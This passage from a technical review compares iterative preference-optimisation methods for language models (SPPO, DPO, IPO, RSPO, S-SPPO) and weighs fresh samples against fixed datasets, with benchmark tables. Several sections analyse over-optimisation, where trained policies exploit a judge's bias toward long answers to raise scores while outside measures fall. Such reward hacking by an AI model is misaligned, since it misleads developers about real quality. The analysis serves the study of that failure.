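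Wang and colleagues tested the method on safety, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a preference model of the same size. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. After three rounds, the trained model won 79.5% of comparisons and lost 9.6%. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 30.1% and lost 15.7%, which they attribute to overfitting against a single opponent. Keeping the magnet fixed also gave worse results. Gains in general ability were small. Four rounds raised a Llama-3-8B model's average on six standard benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

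These scores don't measure how close the language models came to equilibrium. Wang and colleagues measured that distance in Kuhn poker, a card game small enough to solve exactly, where standard reinforcement learning algorithms failed to converge. Over three rounds of language-model training, the risk of policies circling the equilibrium is probably minor. If one response beats all the others, small multiplicative-weights steps raise its probability every time, and the last policy converges without a magnet.

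## Three rounds of SPPO, DPO and IPO with one small judge

The main experimental evidence that SPPO works in practice comes from a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter assistant model, with SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO, using the same prompts, judge and number of rounds for each. Current models are much better than Mistral-7B and the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, but the experiment is still worth studying because only the loss and its tuned settings differ between the runs, and because two later groups repeated and extended parts of it.

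### The recipe and the judge

The recipe came from Snorkel AI, a training-data company that released an iterative DPO model in early 2024. The recipe takes about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, without their responses, and splits them evenly across three rounds, 20,000 to each. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt, PairRM picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on that pair.

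Wu and colleagues say they use new prompts in every round to avoid overfitting. After one round, the policy has shifted towards particular answers to that round's prompts. If it answered the same prompts again, it would repeat many of those answers, and training would reinforce any mistakes the judge had made about them.

PairRM reads a prompt and two responses together. According to LLM-Blender, which built it, this side-by-side reading helps it pick up subtle differences. Its output is a relative score $s(y,y';x)$, and the logistic function turns this into a probability:

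$$\mathbb{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(y,y';x)\big)$$

PairRM's scores need not be transitive, so it can represent circular preferences. Wu and colleagues choose the training pair by averaging each response's scores against all five samples and taking the responses with the highest and lowest averages. SPPO's targets use averaged probabilities instead of averaged scores.

For a model of 0.4 billion parameters, PairRM is good at judging ordinary conversation. LLM-Blender reports that it agreed with 59% of human judgements on answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test questions, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 34% for guessing. On the *RewardBench* (2024) test collection, PairRM picked the better answer in 90.2% of ordinary chat pairs but only 52.2% of difficult ones. It scored 49.0% on reasoning and 40.1% on safety, where guessing would score 50%.

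PairRM also accepts at most 412 tokens of each response, or very roughly 1,650 characters of English. Mistral's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions already averaged 1,676 characters before training. If the experiment kept this limit, PairRM scored many answers without their endings.

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to choose each method's training settings, picking those with the highest win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. A flaw in PairRM could therefore affect both the preference pairs and the choice of settings.

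### Results by round

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent, and average answer lengths in characters.

| | SPPO win rate | SPPO length | DPO win rate | DPO length | IPO win rate | IPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11 | 1,676 | 17.11 | 1,676 | 17.11 | 1,676 |
| Round 1 | 24.79 | 1,855 | 23.81 | 1,723 | 23.78 | 1,693 |
| Round 2 | 26.89 | 2,019 | 24.23 | 2,028 | 21.08 | 2,660 |
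| Round 3 | 28.53 | 2,163 | 22.30 | 2,189 | 20.06 | 2,760 |

The first round brought a gain of about seven points with every loss. The methods then diverged. SPPO kept improving, DPO levelled off and fell back, and IPO lost ground in both later rounds. (The text of the paper gives IPO a best rate of 25.45%, which does not match its own table.)

Some of the first-round gain was available without any training. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each instruction from the original model and kept the one PairRM ranked highest, the win rate rose to 22.45%. The first round can be seen as building this selection into the model, so that users don't have to wait for 16 answers.

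SPPO's lead over DPO is less certain than the table suggests. Snorkel AI also trained a model with three rounds of DPO, using the same starting point, judge and prompt split, and it scored 26.39%. That is 4.1 points above Wu and colleagues' own DPO run and 2.1 points below SPPO. The gap between the two DPO runs is therefore larger than SPPO's lead over the better one.

The comparison of answer lengths also depends on which DPO run is used. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO's growth in length as moderate, comparing its answers with those of Snorkel's DPO model, which average 2,736 characters. In their own DPO run, answers averaged 2,189 characters, almost the same as with SPPO. SPPO's advantage over that run therefore can't come from length alone, but the run also doesn't support the idea that SPPO keeps answers shorter than DPO does.

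In an ablation of SPPO, Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the chosen winner and loser instead of all five samples, while still picking the pair from five. The third-round result barely changed, from 28.53% to 28.26%, and the answers were about 200 characters shorter. The finer estimate therefore added little, and any real advantage over DPO more likely comes from SPPO's separate target for each response.

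The same procedure also worked on a stronger model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 22.92% and reached 31.73%, 35.15% and 38.77% after one, two and three rounds of SPPO, while its answers grew only from 1,899 to 2,066 characters. Wu and colleagues did not run DPO or IPO on Llama, so these figures don't compare the losses. With a different judge, the single round of DPO in *REBEL* gave the same Llama model a higher score than three rounds of SPPO did here, so the choice of judge may matter more than the choice of loss.

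### IPO and the judge's preferences

PairRM's rankings differ from AlpacaEval's. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare all the trained models, it ranked each round's model above the previous one for every loss. It ranked SPPO above IPO after the first two rounds, but IPO above SPPO after the third. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is the evaluator, third-round IPO scored 8.5 points below SPPO and also below first-round IPO. When a judge's score keeps rising while an outside measure falls, it is usually a sign of over-optimisation.

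Wu and colleagues blame a bias in PairRM towards long answers, which they think IPO exploited. The jump in answer length from 1,693 to 2,660 characters in one round fits this explanation. Snorkel had raised a similar worry about its own model.

However, PairRM does not simply pick the longest answer. When it chose the best of 16 answers from the original model, its choices averaged 1,529 characters, shorter than that model's usual answers. It also chose slightly shorter answers than usual from Snorkel's model, and slightly longer ones from the SPPO models. The losses may also contribute to the growth in length. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can build up a large log-ratio from small changes in each token's probability.

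Repeated rounds of training can turn a small bias into a large one. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes how this happens with length. Long answers win, training makes them more probable, and the next round starts from longer samples. The judge in that work was the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, and winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. After a length penalty was added to the reward, winners were on average 21 characters shorter than losers.

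Penalising length is risky because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing corrections often go too far and harm the trained model. It proposes a narrower standard for judges, under which extra words alone should never make a wrong answer beat a right one. Its test uses school mathematics questions, for which correct answers can be short or long.

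The length correction in AlpacaEval can also fail. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the regression needs both long and short answers from a model to estimate how length affects its win rate. If nearly all of the model's answers are long, the estimate is an extrapolation. This could apply to IPO, whose answers averaged 2,760 characters, while Dubois and colleagues list 2,049 for the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. But IPO also did badly without the correction. Its raw win rate fell from 23.38% in the second round to 22.47% in the third, even though its answers grew longer. SPPO's third-round model had a raw win rate of 31.02%.

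### Mathematics and follow-up questions

Gains on AlpacaEval did not always carry over to other tests. The clearest loss was on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems with known answers. Three rounds of DPO lowered accuracy from 41.93% to 32.30%, mostly in the third round. IPO ended at 37.45% and Snorkel's DPO model at 36.77%. SPPO rose to 44.35% in its second round and finished at 42.68%, slightly above the original model.

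No method gained much in mathematics, which is unsurprising given PairRM's weakness on reasoning. That weakness alone can't explain why DPO lost almost ten points and SPPO lost none, since both used the same judge. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause of DPO's loss. It lowers the probability of winning answers, so it may have made correct working less likely.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 marks a model's answers to 80 two-turn questions on a ten-point scale. With SPPO, the average score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round, then rose to 7.49 after the second and 7.59 after the third. Wu and colleagues say they are not certain why it fell at first. Most of that drop came from the second turn, a follow-up question, where the score fell from 7.25 to 6.79. DPO stayed between 7.02 and 7.09 throughout. SPPO's final gain of 0.08 is too small to mean much on 80 questions.

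SPPO did better on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user queries with the same kind of evaluation as AlpacaEval. Its win rate rose from 12.6% to 18.7%, 20.4% and 23.3% over the three rounds, compared with 20.7% for Snorkel's model.

### Did SPPO avoid over-optimisation?

Wu and colleagues conclude from best-of-16 reranking that SPPO had not over-optimised against PairRM. Selecting the answer PairRM ranked highest among 16 from the third-round model raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.6 points, to 32.13%. They reason that if the policy had learned to produce whatever PairRM scores highly regardless of quality, the answers PairRM ranked highest would no longer be better than the rest.

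This test is a poor way to detect exploitation. Reranking raised the win rate of Snorkel's DPO model by the same 3.6 points, although its answers were far longer. Wu and colleagues report no reranking result for IPO, the run with the clearest signs of exploitation, so we don't know whether the test would have detected even that case. A more basic problem is that reranking measures whether a judge can find better answers among one policy's samples, which the judge may still be able to do after training has made the average answer worse.

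A more direct test is to keep training. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, repeated the SPPO experiment on Mistral-7B with the default settings and continued for nine rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 26.36 | 28.38 | 29.17 | 28.45 | 27.93 | 28.03 | 25.46 | 22.94 | 24.47 |
| Raw win rate | 24.04 | 27.43 | 29.75 | 30.20 | 30.11 | 30.99 | 28.25 | 28.26 | 28.57 |
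| Length | 1,802 | 1,909 | 2,051 | 2,257 | 2,301 | 2,435 | 2,471 | 2,691 | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaked in round three, where Wu and colleagues had stopped, and by round eight it was lower than after round one. Raw win rates kept rising until round six, so using them alone to decide when to stop would have meant training for three rounds past the length-controlled peak. Answers grew longer in every round.

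Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation, which is probably right, but some of it may be ordinary overfitting. Their prompts were also in three portions, so the later rounds presumably reused them. Either way, Wu and colleagues' third-round model was near its best because training stopped in time. SPPO's loss does not prevent the decline for long, because its moving reference never pulls the policy back to the original model.

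### A general judge on general prompts

The experiment shows that new responses and a small judge can improve a model in a familiar domain, but it doesn't test adaptation to a new one. The prompts, starting models and test instructions are all general, and PairRM had already been trained on UltraFeedback. The same judge might do much worse in a specialised field, since its judgements of reasoning are already guesswork on these easier, general prompts.

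In its model card, Snorkel AI describes PairRM as a general-purpose choice for a demonstration and says that most business uses need task-specific reward models guided by subject experts. The company sells help with building such models, and the card includes no experiment to support the advice, but PairRM's uneven scores on RewardBench make the advice reasonable.

### RSPO: a penalty for leaving the original model

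Tang and colleagues' remedy for the late decline is RSPO (regularised self-play policy optimisation), which adds one term to the SPPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RSPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}+\lambda\,R(\pi_\theta,\pi_0)$$

$R$ measures how far the policy has moved from the original model $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike SPPO's moving reference, $\pi_0$ stays the same in every round.

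Tang and colleagues tried several measures of distance. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is the penalty in the classical objective. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, grows when the policy gives low probability to answers that the original model would give. They prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game if the samples come from the current policy and the penalty meets a convexity condition. Forward KL alone does not meet this condition, but a mixture of forward and reverse KL does.

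The penalty is fairly gentle. Tang and colleagues estimate reverse KL with the squared log-ratio between the policy and $\pi_0$. In the first round $\pi_t$ and $\pi_0$ are the same, so the loss for one response is lowest at its SPPO target divided by $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, their usual setting, the target of 133 in the earlier three-response example becomes 89, which is still impossible to reach. In later rounds, the pull toward $\pi_0$ grows for responses whose probability has already moved far from its original value.

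On Mistral-7B, a mixture of forward KL ($\lambda=0.1$) and reverse KL ($\lambda=0.5$) gave length-controlled win rates of 23.16%, 27.91% and 35.44% after one, two and three rounds. The mixture was behind SPPO after the first round and almost seven points ahead after the third. Reverse KL alone reached 34.21%. The gains over SPPO were smaller on other models. Reverse KL reached 43.66% on Llama-3-8B, where SPPO reached 38.77%, and 51.83% on a Gemma 2 model, where SPPO reached 50.54%.

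Reverse KL also made answers more varied. Tang and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured their overlap with Self-BLEU, where a lower score means more variety. After three rounds, the score was 0.758 for SPPO and 0.691 for reverse-KL RSPO. Keeping a policy close to a varied original model seems to prevent its answers from converging on one style.

Length is still a problem. Llama's answers averaged 2,504 characters with RSPO and 2,066 with SPPO. On Mistral, a stronger reverse-KL penalty made answers longer, while forward KL made them shorter but lowered the win rate, so Tang and colleagues mixed the two. They describe the mixture as a way of optimising the length-controlled win rate, so they tuned the penalty towards the same metric they used to evaluate it. Reducing the forward weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered that win rate from 35.44% to 32.24%. On UltraFeedback prompts,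 a separate reward model, ArmoRM, gave RSPO and SPPO almost the same overall scores, 0.719 and 0.716.

On Llama, SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model performed about as well as RSPO with PairRM. Tang and colleagues present this as a saving in parameters, since RSPO uses the smaller judge. For someone adapting a model to a new domain, the result also suggests that improving the judge can help about as much as improving the loss.

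### S-SPPO: smaller targets for similar answers

In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace part of SPPO's instability to individual labels. They found that PairRM often strongly favours one of two answers that mean nearly the same thing. At $\eta=1000$, a trivial difference in wording can therefore produce a very large target.

Their method, S-SPPO, shrinks the margin according to how similar the two answers are. A small separate model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and $S$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. The new win rate is

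$$\hat P_c(y)=\tfrac12+(1-S)\big(\hat P(y)-\tfrac12\big)$$

If the winner's estimated win rate is 0.8, SPPO's target for the winner's log-ratio is 300. S-SPPO reduces this target to 15 when the similarity $S$ between the two answers is 0.95, and to 180 when it is 0.4. Because $S$ is the same whichever answer comes first, the calibrated pairwise preferences still define a constant-sum game.

A second term in the loss pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the winner and the loser. Chen and colleagues add it because shrinking many targets could leave the policy unable to distinguish similar answers. It may also reduce displacement, which Razin and colleagues found to be worst when the two representations are alike.

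The table compares third-round results on AlpacaEval, with Wu and colleagues' figures for SPPO.

| | Mistral-7B win rate | Length | Llama-3-8B win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 28.53 | 2,163 | 38.77 | 2,066 |
| RSPO | 35.44 | 2,286 | 43.66 | 2,504 |
| S-SPPO | 30.84 | 2,326 | 40.95 | 2,287 |

S-SPPO's gains of about two points are small relative to the test's uncertainty. Chen and colleagues also ran a newer version of the evaluator, which gave the published SPPO Llama model 44.79% instead of 38.77% and S-SPPO 47.46%, a similar lead. In an ablation with this evaluator, shrinking the targets on its own gave 46.16% and the representation term gave 45.20%.

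Their tests of SPPO's Llama models add to the evidence about over-optimisation. Over the three rounds, the AlpacaEval score rose, but the MT-Bench average fell from 8.01 to 7.93 and the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 31.0% to 29.8%. Chen and colleagues call the Arena-Hard drop a severe collapse, which is too strong for 1.2 points on 500 queries. Still, neither test shows any benefit from the second and third rounds. With S-SPPO, the MT-Bench average rose from 8.03 to 8.22 and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 30.0% to 31.5%.

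A round took about 66 minutes with or without the calibration, including roughly 49 minutes to generate and judge answers. A poor similarity estimate can weaken the training signal but can't reverse PairRM's choice of winner. In mathematics and programming, though, a single minus sign can separate a right answer from a wrong one, and Chen and colleagues warn that general-purpose similarity models often miss such details. The same could happen in medicine if two answers differed only in the dose. S-SPPO would treat them as nearly equivalent, so the model would learn little from the comparison even if the judge had chosen correctly.

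## Fresh samples compared with a fixed dataset

SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO all sampled new answers in every round, so comparing them can't show how much the sampling contributes. Training once on a fixed dataset of preference pairs would save the time spent on sampling.

In several experiments, fresh samples helped even when the judge was trained only on the same fixed dataset. In theory, they might not help at all in this case. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a judge's verdicts on new answers can't contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset did. A judge trained on a larger outside collection does add new information.

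### What a fixed dataset leaves out

One explanation is coverage, which is how well the answers in a dataset represent those a trained policy might give. Training on a fixed dataset can also change the probabilities of answers outside it.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. A and B are reasonable, while C is nonsense that the model rarely produces. The dataset compares only A with B, and A wins. The table shows two policies that training might produce, with $\beta=1$.

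| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Cautious policy | 0.742 | 0.248 | 0.010 | 0.288 | 0.13 |
| Drifted policy | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.288 | 2.15 |

Both trained policies make A three times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. But the drifted policy produces nonsense 60% of the time, and no pair in the dataset can correct it.

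Fresh samples quickly expose the problem, because five from the drifted policy have a 99% chance of including C, compared with 5% for five from the reference. The judge can then reject C, and the next round of training makes it rarer. This only works if the judge recognises C as nonsense.

### The theory of coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into theorems in *The Importance of Online Data*. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference, $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. In the example, the largest ratio is 1.5 for the cautious policy and 60 for the drifted one.

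Global coverage means that one constant, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, bounds the ratio for every possible policy, even one that always writes the same gibberish. Local coverage requires a bound, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's own responses, and let $J$ be the classical objective of reward minus KL penalty. Then

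$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)$$

DPO on fixed pairs produces $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, and online RLHF produces $\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ using PPO or a similar algorithm with a reward model trained on the same pairs. Online RLHF measures the KL penalty on samples from the current policy, so drift from the reference raises the penalty immediately. If the reward model's scores never exceed $R'$ in absolute value, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$, but DPO has no such limit.

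The proof for DPO uses three responses, and the reference model never produces the third. If DPO learns the rewards of the first two almost perfectly but sets both too low by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, each of their probabilities is $\exp(-\sqrt{\epsilon}/\beta)$ times its ideal value. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}=0.01$, the two probabilities add up to 0.905, so the remaining 9.5% has to go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. A real language model gives every text some tiny probability, so its coverage ratio is finite, but the ratio is so large that DPO's guarantee is very weak.

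These theorems don't directly cover iterative DPO. Song and colleagues leave the analysis of methods that label fresh samples for future work. The local constant can also be large, since a small KL divergence still allows a huge ratio for a rare response.

They also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps DPO's fixed pairs but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. These samples need no labels, so no improvement can come from a judge. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a GPT-4-judged win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. The model's MT-Bench score barely changed with HyPO, from 8.10 to 8.09, but fell to 7.75 with DPO.

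Training should sometimes raise the probability of responses that are not in the data. Song and colleagues describe a toy model in which $y_2$ lies halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$, and all three start with probability one third. If the data show only that $y_2$ beats $y_1$, training might move the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, respectively. This makes $y_2$ less likely even though it won the comparison, but the shift towards $y_3$ is correct if quality keeps improving in the same direction, which a fixed dataset offers no way to check.

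### Same loss, different samples

The most careful early test was Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind RSPO). It used the IPO loss throughout and changed only where the responses came from. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model replaced human annotators and relabelled four public datasets. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online runs, a smaller judge model was trained on the same labels and then ranked fresh samples.

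Online training gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised, and the judge became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether coverage explained the gap. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them as a fixed dataset. Offline training barely improved on most tasks, even though this dataset had exactly the same coverage as the online run. Only on Chatbot Arena data did offline training come close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply when the shuffling went beyond a certain point. Training on answers like those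 the policy currently gives therefore seems to matter.

High-quality answers in a fixed dataset did not make up for the lack of fresh samples. A new policy starting from scratch improved only slightly when the dataset consisted of pairs from a fully trained online policy. Fixed datasets worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

This complicates the theory but doesn't contradict it. Song and colleagues attribute the advantage of online RLHF to checking the current policy's behaviour, which a shuffled record of another run doesn't allow, even if it is varied. However, coverage explained more of the gap when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the preferred responses and, on some tasks, when the policy was larger.

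In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples matter most. They gave a language model artificial goals based on answer length, so that they always knew the true reward, and varied how recent a version of the policy generated each batch of samples. Freshness made almost no difference when the goal was an answer of typical length. When the goal was the shortest possible answer, which the model rarely gave at first, fresher samples led to faster and better learning, and the advantage was largest when the preference data also looked unlike the model's own answers.

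This suggests that fresh samples are most useful in a new domain when the model rarely writes in the desired style. If it usually writes that way already, a fixed dataset may be enough.

### How often to resample

Iterative training generates new samples once per round, whereas fully online training does so after every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a range of such schedules at Meta, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer. For ordinary user requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM, ranked the responses. The table gives percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests and percentage win rates, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, on two general tests.

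| | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

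Even offline DPO used the starting model's own answers here, so its difference from the other rows comes from resampling as the policy changes. Resampling accounts for almost half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and more than half on AlpacaEval. Sampling after every step had no consistent advantage over sampling every 5, 10 or (in mathematics) 100 steps. Sampling less often is also easier, because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for the latest weights.

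The limit depends on the data. For the general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues found updates every 100 steps too unstable to use. They had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps covered them all.

The AlpacaEval scores look too high for an 8-billion-parameter model of that generation. Answers grew longer during training on general requests, and Lanchantin and colleagues suspect the policy was exploiting the reward model's preference for length. To limit this, they chose which checkpoint to test by its length-adjusted reward. The ranking of online DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard also depends on the evaluator. When GPT-4o graded the answers, GRPO led by 54.3% to 50.4%.

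Training on general requests alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing mathematics and general requests in each batch, with the checker scoring mathematics and the reward model scoring everything else, raised Math500 accuracy to 57.3% and gave slightly better general scores than training on general requests alone. Adapting a model to one domain is therefore likely to worsen its performance in others unless the prompts include other tasks.

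Open-model developers have moved towards online training, although many still use preference tuning as one stage. Mistral AI was an early user of offline DPO in 2023. DeepSeek later trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO at scale, on open-ended tasks and tasks with checkable answers. By April 2026, Zhao and colleagues described a trend towards systems that combine fixed demonstrations, preference optimisation, online reinforcement learning and later training on a teacher model's outputs. GRPO became popular because of reasoning models. Lanchantin and colleagues' results give little reason to prefer it to frequently updated DPO in domains where only a preference judge is available.

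### Getting the gain without resampling

Zhang and colleagues credit much of the benefit of iteration to the separate judge. In a controlled experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue data labelled by a larger gold model. A separate reward model built from the same Pythia model predicted the gold model's preferences better than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, and was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 new answers.

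A further test suggests why. The implicit reward could memorise randomly flipped labels completely, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. A reward model that is less able to memorise errors has to rely on broader patterns.

Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation), trains a separate judge on the fixed pairs and has it estimate how likely each winner was to win. The policy then learns from the same pairs, but with a softer target:

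$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

In ordinary DPO, the target preference probability is always 1. In DP3O, it is 0.8 if the judge gives the winner a 60% chance and $\alpha=0.5$. Close comparisons therefore change the policy less than clear ones. The table shows average win rates (%) according to the gold model, including runs in which Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the training labels.

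| | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but with clean labels iterative DPO is almost five points ahead, so the judge explains only part of iterative DPO's advantage. They also say that earlier studies overlooked the judge's quality. This is unfair to Tang and colleagues, who compared the accuracy of separate judges and policies. But among Tang and colleagues' offline policies, ranking fixed pairs more accurately was not associated with writing better responses.

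The runs with flipped labels are more relevant to new domains. With 45% of labels flipped, the judge was barely better than guessing, and each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse. A generic judge in an unfamiliar field could cause a similar decline. DP3O needs labelled pairs to start, so it can't solve a cold start by itself, but the loop can also use softer targets, such as the win rates SPPO uses.

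### When a fixed dataset wins

A fixed dataset can be better if the policy is weak. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds and tried every order of fixed and fresh data. The fixed data were UltraFeedback's existing responses, and PairRM labelled both kinds. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent:

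| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Fixed | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Fresh | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Fresh, then fixed | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama, which had already undergone extensive preference training, did best with fresh data in both rounds. Zephyr, which had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, did much better when fixed data came first. Fresh data lowered Phi-2's score in the first round, and fixed data barely helped it. Fixed data also beat fresh data for Qwen2.5-1.5B (7.24% against 4.85% after one round) and Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia's scores never rose above 3%, so its results mean little.

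Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the "preference injection" stage, the model hasn't yet learned what good answers look like and needs varied examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good answers and benefits more from high-quality examples. To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, while UltraFeedback's raised it by 12.7. After a round of training on fixed data, Llama's answers raised the score by 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback data raised it by 3.0.

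One way to choose between fixed and fresh data is to have a judge compare the policy's own answers with the fixed ones, prompt by prompt, and train on whichever set wins more often. Llama's own answers won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After one round of fixed data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and fresh data became the better choice. The test failed once, when Zephyr's answers won 58% of comparisons after a round of fresh data but fixed data still gave the larger gain.

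The two stages may simply reflect that a model learns more from other models' answers when those are better than its own. Today's models are far stronger than Zephyr or Phi-2, and most would probably behave like Llama on general prompts. The same model could still behave like Zephyr in a language it writes badly or on a type of document it has rarely seen. Running the comparison before committing to several rounds of sampling takes little compute, although the result depends on how good the judge is in that domain.

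### Answers the policy never gives

Sampling can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces. If a good answer has a probability of 1%, five samples have about a 5% chance of including it. If its probability is 0.01%, the chance is about 0.05%, and a round of 20,000 such prompts would yield about ten good answers. A fact the model has never encountered may never appear, except by a lucky guess.

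Whether a prompt produces a preference pair depends on the judge. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, training skipped prompts whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, because they gave no preference pair. These made up about half of the prompts in each batch. A reward model, however, always ranks one answer highest. If all five answers give the wrong drug dose, the highest-ranked one still becomes the preferred answer in a training pair, and the policy learns to favour it.

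Facts and formats that the policy doesn't know have to come from outside. Zhao and colleagues note that responses from people or other models can demonstrate behaviour that the policy doesn't yet produce reliably. Supervised fine-tuning on a modest set of worked examples may be enough to teach a required report format. A large body of unfamiliar knowledge may require continued pretraining, in which the model trains on ordinary text from the domain before any preference tuning. Zephyr's results support this order, since its own samples became much more useful after a round of training on other models' answers.

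### Which prompts to use

A cold-start domain usually has plenty of prompts, but using them all may be a mistake. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts by sampling ten answers to each and averaging a reward model's scores, with lower averages indicating harder prompts. They then trained each of two models on its own answers with one round of DPO, using all the prompts, a random 30% or the easiest 30%.

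| | Tülu 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Tülu 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 34.37 | 38.8 | 29.24 | 21.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.48 | 34.1 | 27.88 | 20.2 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.89 | 40.1 | 31.43 | 23.1 |

Training on only the easiest prompts, less than a third of the data, gave the best results on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. For Tülu, 30% was the best of the proportions tried on AlpacaEval, so that score may be slightly inflated. The gains on Arena-Hard are smaller.

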